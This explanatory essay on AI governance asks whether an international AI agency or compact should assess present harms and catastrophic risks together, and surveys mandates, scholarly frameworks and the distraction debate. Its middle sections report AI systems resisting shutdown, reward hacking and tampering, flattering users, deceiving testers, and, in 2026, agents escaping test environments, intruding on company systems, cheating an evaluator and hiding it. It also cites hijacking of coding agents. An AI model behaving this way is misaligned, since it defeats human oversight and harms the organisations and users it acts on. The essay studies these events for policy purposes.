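# Should an international AI agency or compact assess near-term and long-term risks together?

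## What a shared assessment of AI risk is and why its scope is disputed

A shared assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) risk is an account of what AI's risks are, how likely they are and how severe, which several countries accept as a starting point for policy. Governments usually assign the work to a body of experts through a founding text, the mandate, which defines the risks the body will assess. The mandate can cover everything from harms that people already suffer, such as fraud and sexual abuse imagery, to catastrophes that have not happened, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems. It can also cover much less, and governments and researchers disagree about which is wiser.

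In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked a new scientific panel to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence" but excluded military matters. That wording covers school tutoring software and AI systems that disobey their operators, but not autonomous weapons.

More founding texts may follow. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable systems that can do many different tasks) and a possible international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Two months later the UN Secretary-General urged governments to act within twelve months, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*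 (2026).

### Assessing risks, agreeing principles, enforcing duties

People who argue about the scope of "an international AI body" often have different jobs in mind for it. One is assessment, in which experts describe the risks and the evidence for them. Another is agreeing principles, in which governments decide what ought to happen in response. A third is enforcement, which means checking whether states or companies have kept their promises and imposing consequences on those that have not. An agency is a standing organisation with staff and powers, and it could do all three jobs. A compact is an agreement among states on principles or duties, and it may not need an organisation.

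The UN separates scientific assessment of AI from discussion of what to do about it. Its scientific panel carries out the assessment, while governments and other interested parties discuss the response at a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. The panel will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the Dialogue has no regulatory powers either.

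*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that an international body might perform, from research to control over computer chips, and groups them into four model institutions, each with precedents in other fields.

| Model institution | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change; the scientific panel on the ozone layer | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
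| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency; International Civil Aviation Organization; Financial Action Task Force | Persuading states to join; keeping pace with the technology; keeping to a suitable scope |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the Global Fund | Spreading dangerous technology along with useful technology; weak local infrastructure |
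| AI Safety Project | Conduct technical safety research on a large scale | CERN, the particle physics laboratory; ITER, the fusion project | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from those companies |

Only the Commission has assessment as its main job. The Governance Organization is responsible for both standards and enforcement, and Ho and colleagues were more tentative about enforcement. They described a range of ways to monitor compliance, from least to most intrusive. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An outside body could examine whether countries have adopted the recommended rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does to combat money laundering. Inspectors could visit large data centres, somewhat as they now visit nuclear sites. States find more intrusive monitoring harder to agree on. States could also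 penalize violations without using force, by refusing AI products much as many now refuse flights from places that lack aviation certification.

The right scope depends on what the institution is meant to do. Ho and colleagues imagined their Commission covering a wide range of subjects, including AI's uses in poor countries, the effect of regulation on innovation, who receives the benefits, and dangerous capabilities. They wanted their Governance Organization to focus only on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, because billions of people already use AI and one organisation could not oversee all of it efficiently. Even this narrow focus would be hard to maintain, because systems that counted as frontier a year earlier are soon outdated and available everywhere, so the organisation would have to keep redefining which systems it covers.

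Reasons to keep enforcement narrow therefore do not, by themselves, justify keeping assessment narrow. Drafters can ask experts to report on biased hiring software without authorizing inspections of employers. The separation may be harder to maintain in practice, since a government that expects the listed risks to become legal duties later has a reason to dispute what goes on the list.

Even a broad mandate would not remove some limits of assessment. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, expert consensus on risks helps make AI development safer and spread its benefits, but it does not harmonise national regulation or relieve the competitive pressure that discourages states from regulating. They also doubted that a Commission would reach consensus. The climate panel's most recent assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there was no comparable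 body of research on advanced AI. Including many countries gives an institution legitimacy but might make agreement harder on a subject this uncertain. Ho and colleagues thought smaller, less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change.

Two bodies now do roughly the work of that Commission. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advise them. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio chairs it jointly with the journalist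 Maria Ressa. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), published that July, covers AI's benefits as well as its risks.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

People usually describe the choice of scope as one between near-term harms and long-term risks. Near-term harms are those that researchers have already documented or expect soon. For example, the Scientific Panel found that AI-generated sexual abuse imagery is circulating more often online, and that its main victims are women and children. Criminals also use AI to write and voice their scams. Bengio and colleagues consider this well documented, although nobody has systematic figures on how common it is.

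"Long-term risks" usually means severe harms from more capable AI. The standard examples are an engineered pandemic, in which someone uses AI to design or make a pathogen they would otherwise lack the skill to create, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot stop them. Both are catastrophic risks, meaning they could cause mass deaths or lasting damage to society.

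The labels sound like dates on a calendar. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how writers on AI ethics had actually used them and found four different questions underneath:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects on society come at once or much further in the future?
- Certainty: do researchers understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
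- Extremity: is the concern with harms of every size, or with especially large ones?

Each question has a range of answers rather than two. Writers switch between the questions without noticing, sometimes within a single pair of definitions. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues by time, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly with much more advanced AI. Neither definition covers an effect that today's systems will have in twenty years.

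Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether the injustices that current algorithms perpetuate might do irreversible damage to equality, and how data-hungry software might change what people expect of privacy. Both questions concern near-term technology whose consequences may last a very long time. They worried that researchers would neglect such questions because neither the near-term nor the long-term camp would see them as its own. Two international bodies that divided the subject into near-term and long-term risks could neglect them for the same reason.

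The pandemic example is hard to classify for a different reason. It is called a "long-term" risk, but models that may contribute to it are already on the market. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The harm could be extreme, though its likelihood is uncertain. The Scientific Panel reported that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered pathogens, but that the true extent of the danger is poorly understood.

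Recent evidence also makes it outdated to classify loss of control as only a long-term risk. According to the Scientific Panel, AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in December 2026, links the growing debate about risk to recent incidents in which AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) escaped their testing environments. An escape from a test is far from a catastrophe, and how much we can infer about one from the other is open to argument.

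Confusing the questions can also make people argue over claims that don't conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange as a disagreement over how important it was to work on the problem already and how much such work could achieve. Delegates negotiating a mandate could easily repeat the mistake, with one side saying that catastrophe is decades away and the other that it would be terrible.

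Clearer words will not end the disagreement, and Prunkl and Whittlestone did not expect them to. The disagreement is partly about values, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future generations, or whether the worst off should come first. It is also about facts, especially how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not yet exist. Their advice was also meant for researchers, who can choose different projects, while states drafting a joint text have to agree.

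One of their four questions, on "impacts", needs to be split before a drafter can use it, because it covers both when a harm begins and how long it lasts. Algorithms that entrench inequality, for example, cause harm now that will perhaps last for generations. With that change, the analysis can help a drafter name the kind of risk the governments mean. A mandate to assess "long-term risks" leaves the experts to guess whether that means severe risks, uncertain ones, or those of future systems. Bengio and colleagues were more specific when they defined emerging risks by the capability of the system alone. Their category includes some risks that are already causing documented harm and others that are uncertain but could be severe.

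### The Bletchley Declaration

Researchers were divided over these priorities well before governments took them up. In 2018, Seth Baum wrote of "presentists", who wanted attention on existing AI, and "futurists", who wanted it on radically more powerful systems. The dispute over what an international assessment should cover dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the first of a series that continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Britain called the meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). But 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a text there with a broader scope.

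In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories first called human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy "critically important" issues and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. In the next paragraph they turned to frontier AI, where they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or through AI that departs from human intentions. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they described a deeper understanding of frontier risks as "especially urgent". Deceptive content appears in both paragraphs, first as a general concern and then as disinformation that frontier systems may amplify.

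Supporters of a broad assessment and supporters of a narrow one can therefore both quote the Declaration, but as a basis for joint scientific work it favours a narrow assessment of frontier risks. The signatories promised to cooperate on the "broad range of risks" through existing international forums and other initiatives. On frontier risks, they promised to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, and they set an agenda for these risks that begins with a shared scientific understanding of them.

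Supporters of a broad assessment can still point to the agenda itself, because the signatories placed that scientific work within "a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI". Their definition of the frontier also changes over time, since it covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and it includes some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. They also left countries free to classify risks according to national circumstances.

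The Safety Report has based two different scopes on the Declaration. Its 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects in 2026, citing the Declaration's passage on the frontier to justify their focus. They cited its passage on human rights and fairness to describe what other assessments, including the Scientific Panel's, would cover.

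## Reasons to assess present harms and future catastrophes together

Bengio and colleagues left bias and privacy out of the 2026 Safety Report, but many researchers and governments would rather assess them alongside the risks it covers. There are five arguments for doing so. Two concern how AI causes harm, one concerns how quickly the evidence changes, and two concern politics and fairness. Not all of them justify a single assessment, because two teams of experts could cover everything between them without working together. A single assessment is justified only if separate teams would miss something or do it badly.

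### One fault, small harms and large ones

If a single defect in how companies build AI causes small harms today and would cause large ones in more capable systems, experts who study the small harms are also learning about the large ones. In that case, a team that studied only catastrophe would ignore most of its evidence.

The Scientific Panel's July 2026 report for the United Nations seems to describe a defect of this kind. It lists bias, sycophancy, deception and loss of control together as risks of alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match human goals and values. Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. But the list alone does not show that the four share a mechanism, because the Panel defined the group by outcome. Any behaviour that departs from human goals belongs in it, whatever the cause.

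Sycophancy has the clearest explanation. People prefer answers that agree with them, so a company that trains a chatbot to give answers people like will tend to get one that agrees. Sycophantic chatbots can encourage paranoid and suicidal thinking in vulnerable users, and the Panel linked these chatbots to documented deaths. It also cited studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions with chatbots that people use for mental health.

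Much the same process can produce agents that act against their instructions. In September, after releasing its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on one such case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief's web page describes two ways in which training goes wrong. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself. With both the chatbot and the agent, developers reward something they can measure, such as a user's approval or a passed test, and training produces a system that is good at the measured thing. This can also lead to deception, because training that rewards passing a check also rewards misleading the checker whenever that works.

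Bias mostly has a different origin, and much of it comes from what the data leave out. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Research on reward hacking would not have caught that error, but more Tigrinya text and a Tigrinya-speaking tester might have. Some bias does come from a badly chosen target, as when software uses past hospital spending on patients to judge how much care they need.

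So three of the four risks plausibly share a mechanism, but even for those three, the argument is weakest where it moves from small harms to large ones. A developer can see flattery in a chatbot's transcripts, retrain the model and check whether the flattery has gone. An agent that can conceal what it is doing can hide the evidence that this check relies on, so lessons from correcting flattery may not apply to it. The Panel reported that researchers increasingly observe models misleading people about their knowledge, plans or capabilities, and that some models may recognise when someone is testing them.

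The argument is stronger for measurement. A model that behaves well only during tests can spoil a test for discrimination as easily as a test for dangerous biological knowledge. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Experts on biased lending and on loss of control both need better access, and independent testing is one of several measures that could reduce both kinds of risk. Security flaws also matter to both. In one set of results the Panel cited, attackers hijacked widely used AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. A thief could exploit that weakness today, as could someone with worse aims once agents run more important systems.

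### Present harms as risk factors

Present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely without sharing a cause with it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes two definitions from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse, or permanent dictatorship. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers, the usual example, might not end civilisation but could push governments towards weapons that would.

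Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that AI is already a risk factor, mainly because it changes who holds power and what people believe. None of the pathways they describe requires AI with human-level general intelligence.

| What AI affects | How the effect spreads | Existential risks it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | An arms race leads developers to neglect safety and governments to neglect other dangers; rivalry may lead to war | Uncontrolled advanced AI; nuclear and biological weapons; others through neglect |
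| Relations between states and technology companies | Lobbying and disputes over regulation impair political decisions | All, through a weaker response |
| Relations between states and citizens | Surveillance helps a repressive government stay in power | Permanent dictatorship |
| Social media | Misinformation and polarisation make collective action harder | Pandemics; climate change; others through weaker politics |
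| Pathogens and the climate, directly | Malicious users design pathogens; training large models produces emissions | Engineered pandemics; climate change |

AI could worsen a pandemic through a familiar harm, misinformation, even if it had no part in creating the virus. Companies use AI to choose the posts that will hold people's attention, and these are often emotional. False claims spread, and people who believe them come to distrust health authorities. When a dangerous virus appears, fewer of those people accept quarantine or vaccination, so an outbreak that a trusted government might have contained keeps spreading. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had misinformation about COVID-19 in mind when they described this pathway.

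They offered all this as a hypothesis. When they compared the pathways, tension between states seemed the most important, because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk they considered, while surveillance affects only one. But counting pathways doesn't measure how much each adds to the danger, and they called such comparisons "speculative at best".

The argument also covers only some present harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced routes to catastrophe from misinformation and surveillance, but not from voice-cloning scams, sexual abuse imagery or biased hiring software. A drafter who relied on this argument alone would rank present harms by how much they add to the risk of catastrophe, which would put some of the cruellest harms last.

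Some proposed pathways from present AI harms to catastrophe end in familiar disasters such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) went further and argued that accumulated harms could themselves cause a collapse. The paper distinguished this accumulative hypothesis from a decisive one, in which a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

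Kasirzadeh illustrated the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals can get into national networks through insecure household devices, and people censor themselves because of surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and the earlier damage prevents anyone from containing the crisis. Markets that were already unstable crash. Unrest spreads because years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust official instructions, and governments absorbed in their own crises cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

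The scenario shows how the parts could fit together but doesn't establish that they will. Kasirzadeh addressed the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations by arguing that today's world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a crisis would spread, but does much less to explain why recovery would be impossible, as the word "existential" requires. Connections can also help countries recover, as when they share vaccines or reroute supplies.

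A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh treated this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring and simulate how disruptions combine, but left open how to set the critical thresholds. According to the Scientific Panel's July report for the United Nations, existing studies offer snapshots of AI's effects on people and society, such as documented harms and case studies, but not the "cumulative trajectory". A drafter could reasonably ask experts to investigate how harms accumulate, but it would be premature to build a mandate on the assumption that this accumulation leads to catastrophe.

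### The 2026 agent incidents

A third, less theoretical argument is that if new evidence keeps turning speculative risks into documented ones, a mandate that separates the two will soon be out of date.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks escaped the environments meant to contain them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no human directed the individual steps, and the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same day,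 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

The Panel's July report relied on laboratory evidence for behaviour of this kind, but by September the Panel was analysing a real intrusion into another company. A mandate drafted that spring might well have listed such intrusions as speculative, which would have been wrong by autumn. The Panel's existing mandate was broad enough to cover the incident and allowed short briefs between annual reports, so it did not need new authority.

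Whether the incident points to a future catastrophe is a separate question. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions had now come together in a real system. The system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing around it stops it. Researchers had long warned that these conditions could together cause people to lose control of an AI system. The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is, but it refused to treat that uncertainty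 as reassuring.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected this account in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the system worked as its makers had built it, because harmful shortcuts become the logical route when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and leaves rules weak or unenforced. They objected that the Panel attributed motives to software, for instance by writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of receiving no reward. In their view, an agent's written reasoning shows only what text is plausible given its training and the situation, so experts should not read intentions into it. They wanted attention on the company that built and deployed the agents, and thought existing liability for corporate misconduct gave governments enough reason to act without relying on a contested story about catastrophe.

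Part of this disagreement is about words. The Panel described "goal" and "seek" as shorthand for observable behaviour, although Tucker and colleagues complained that it did not stick to that usage. Their own explanation, that the set-up makes harmful shortcuts logical, is close to what many researchers mean by misalignment. The deeper disagreement is about what the incident implies for more capable agents. If better security and legal liability would have prevented it and would keep preventing others like it, the main lesson is about negligent companies. But if more capable agents can find gaps in the security and hide their activity, the same precautions will protect people less each year. The Panel itself found that people had overlooked basic precautions, which is good support for the first reading of this incident, but evidence from one summer is not enough to show whether the second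 is right.

If Tucker and colleagues are right that the fault lies in corporate incentives, the same incentives could lead a company to release a flattering chatbot and to test an agent carelessly. The two harms would then still have a common cause, but experts on business and law would be better placed to study it than experts on training methods.

The moving boundary has two weaknesses as an argument about mandates. First, documenting one step towards a catastrophe does not document the rest, so "agents can break out of a test" and "humanity may lose control of AI" need separate entries with separate levels of confidence. Second, the argument works only against mandates that divide risks by date or certainty. The Safety Report's category of emerging risks does neither, so the report could examine the agent incidents without widening its scope. The events of 2026 also give such a body no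 new reason to study biased hiring software.

### Countries outside the discussion

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also concluded from the agent incident that AI failures can cross national borders, and that no single country or organisation sees enough of them to recognise every pattern. A shared assessment therefore needs many countries to contribute evidence as well as accept the result. Governments are unlikely to give time and information to a body that ignores the harms their own citizens report, and an assessment that most of the world had no part in making would lack legitimacy as a shared account.

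Supporters of joint assessment can point out that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, according to a UN Trade and Development figure cited in the Panel's report for the United Nations. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has another 15%.

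AI already harms people in the global South. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries there have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards designed elsewhere may also miss local forms of abuse, such as a scam in an East African language that works through mobile payments. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned in a statement on the UN website that AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". An assessment could also overlook these communities if it covered only the dangers that worry countries where companies build frontier AI.

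A broad text would let governments sign for different reasons. Legal scholars call this kind of arrangement an incompletely theorized agreement. A government that wants help against deepfakes and one that fears engineered pandemics could both support the same body.

The figure of 118 is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't show why countries are absent. A ministry with no AI specialists and a small travel budget may miss meetings whatever is on the agenda, and training or money would then increase participation more than a chapter on bias would. The figure also dates from 2025, before the creation of the Scientific Panel, whose members include experts from Ethiopia, Cabo Verde, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The Center on International Cooperation reported that 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five delegations four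 years earlier. Mentioning AI in a speech is not the same as joining a negotiation, but the increase suggests that lack of interest no longer keeps governments away.

Poorer countries care about future catastrophes as well as present harms. The Panel judged the global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to withstand and repair the damage. An engineered pandemic, for example, would be worst in places with the fewest hospitals. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia all nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report despite its narrow scope. Advising on a report requires little of a government, and a compact with binding duties would require far more, so the legitimacy argument probably matters most when governments expect the assessment to lead to obligations.

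### Fairness to people already harmed

The four arguments so far support attention to present harms partly because it brings better evidence, fewer catastrophes or more members. Many people would say that victims deserve attention regardless.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, urged governments to make AI safety cover the full spectrum of risk in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, but she also described an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She suggested that such harms are existential for the people who suffer them.

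Harris was deliberately using the word in a different sense from Ord's, since none of these cases threatens humanity's future. That year, in an interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak publicly about existential risk, said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own. A ranking by the number of people at risk will always put human extinction first. Harris asked her audience to take the position of one person who has lost everything that matters to them, and who would not be comforted by that ranking.

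People whom AI has already harmed have a claim on public institutions, even if a larger disaster is possible. Many of them were disadvantaged before AI harmed them. If governments reserve the word "safety", and the summits and budgets that go with it, for catastrophic risks, these people will find it harder to get help.

Harris's argument gives governments a strong reason not to ignore present harms, but it does not settle how they should divide experts' time between people already harmed and people who may be harmed later, or whether the same experts should study both. The imprisoned father needs a lawyer and a court that will question the software, and an international scientific report may do nothing for him for years. In fairness, people whom no camera or algorithm has yet harmed also have a claim to protection. They include those who would die in an engineered pandemic, for whom no remedy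 would be possible afterwards.

### Which arguments need a joint assessment

Two separate bodies could satisfy the fairness argument, but only if the one responsible for present harms, such as bias, had about as much money and standing as the one responsible for future catastrophes.

The risk-factor argument calls for the most joint work. If misinformation weakens the response to a pandemic, separate teams studying misinformation and pandemics will each see only part of the process. The argument also has the least evidence behind it, partly because few people have been asked to look for such connections. It does not require one body to do everything. Kasirzadeh proposed a network of bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share their data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. For an assessment, a jointly written chapter on how harms combine might be enough.

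Shared causes are a good reason to study training, testing and access to companies' models jointly, because the same specialists would otherwise do the work twice. They are little reason to cover missing languages or unrepresentative data in the same chapter as loss of control. The agent incidents show that assessment needs to be flexible. A single broad mandate provides that flexibility automatically, but two bodies could provide it as well if their founding texts specified which of them takes up a risk when the evidence changes.

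Legitimacy depends more on a shared membership than on a shared report. One organisation could publish separate volumes on present harms and catastrophic risk and still give every government something it wanted. This would be harder with two organisations, because a government could join the one that served its immediate interests and stay out of the other.

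## The objection that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics object that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Even if an organisation published separate volumes on the two, they would share one budget and a limited number of readers in government, and these critics expect work on catastrophic risk to take most of both. If they are right, drafters have a reason to keep catastrophic risk out of a shared assessment, or at least to protect the work on present harms.

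The objection became prominent in 2023, when critics responded to the publicity around a one-sentence statement signed that May by leading AI scientists and company heads. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The critics' case

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, reports that they dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' two main reasons. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for more powerful AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens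 calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks, which crowds out other people's views.

Four months later, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals made a related complaint in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, and the main British and American trade union federations. The organisers' press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), quotes the letter. It called the summit a "closed door event" that dwelt on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted attention for people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, are judged by lenders on their postcode,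 or are monitored by police using discredited crime-prediction software.

The signatories expected that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and they wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have an equal say. Britain's House of Lords took a similar position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords thought fears about existential risk were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material, but they would not rule out a catastrophe.

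Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers about the harms of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. They sorted the harms into 14 categories. About 42% of the papers discussed bias and prejudice and 27% discussed misinformation, but only about 1% discussed extreme or catastrophic risks. They argued that the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, another intergovernmental effort on AI, had nonetheless given priority to catastrophe and to a narrow, technical idea of safety. They called this difference between research and policy a "visibility gap". They thought governments were missing harms such as the exploitation of workers who label data and the environmental damage from mining minerals for computer chips.

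These figures do not show that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from other harms. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted research papers but not the items on governments' agendas, so they have numbers for only one side of their comparison. The number of papers on a risk is also a poor guide to its seriousness, because researchers can easily test an existing model for prejudice but cannot observe a catastrophe that has not happened.

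The critics describe several different losses. The public might worry less about present harms, lawmakers and regulators might spend their limited time on the wrong problems, or funders might move research money elsewhere. Companies might also gain influence over the agenda. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) explains how this could happen. Warnings about extinction make a company's product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. They also let the company call for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding questions about copyright, privacy and pay raised by its existing products. Academics and campaigners can help companies in this way without meaning to, even when the warnings are true and sincere.

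### The argument as premises and a conclusion

The objection has appeared mostly in newspapers, interviews and blogs, where writers rarely spell out each step. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
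- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. It follows that such discussion does distract from them, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

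For each supposed effect of talk about existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction attracted the money. They thought it simpler to suppose that the success of ChatGPT had led to both the investment and the fear.

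Technology executives are also prominent in policy debates, but money and position could explain the influence of AI companies. Tobacco and energy companies gained their influence while playing down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues agreed that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but disagreed that talk of existential risk caused the lobbying. They thought such talk strengthened the case for regulation.

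There seems to be little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion from present harms to future risks. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be inconsistent with wanting to publicise those risks. Politicians have also acted on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

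The second premise assumes that attention is a fixed quantity, which Swoboda and colleagues doubted. Someone who begins to worry about extinction may also become more interested in AI's other harms. They conceded that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about present harms might prioritize removing prejudiced and abusive material from training data, which someone worried about existential risk might consider ineffective.

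Their criticism of the causal claims is persuasive, because the critics have mostly asserted that talk of extinction produces these effects. Their evidence that present harms are getting enough attention is thinner, consisting largely of one governor's decisions, one executive order and a few corporate episodes. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

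What they said about international meetings matters more to a drafter. They accepted that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, and thought this was to be expected when countries discuss global problems, just as climate summits focus on warming rather than local air pollution. But drafters of an international mandate are deciding whether to follow that custom, so they cannot take it for granted. Some present harms also cross borders. A criminal in one country can use a cloned voice to defraud someone in another, and the victim's police may be unable to do much.

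### Experiments on what people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

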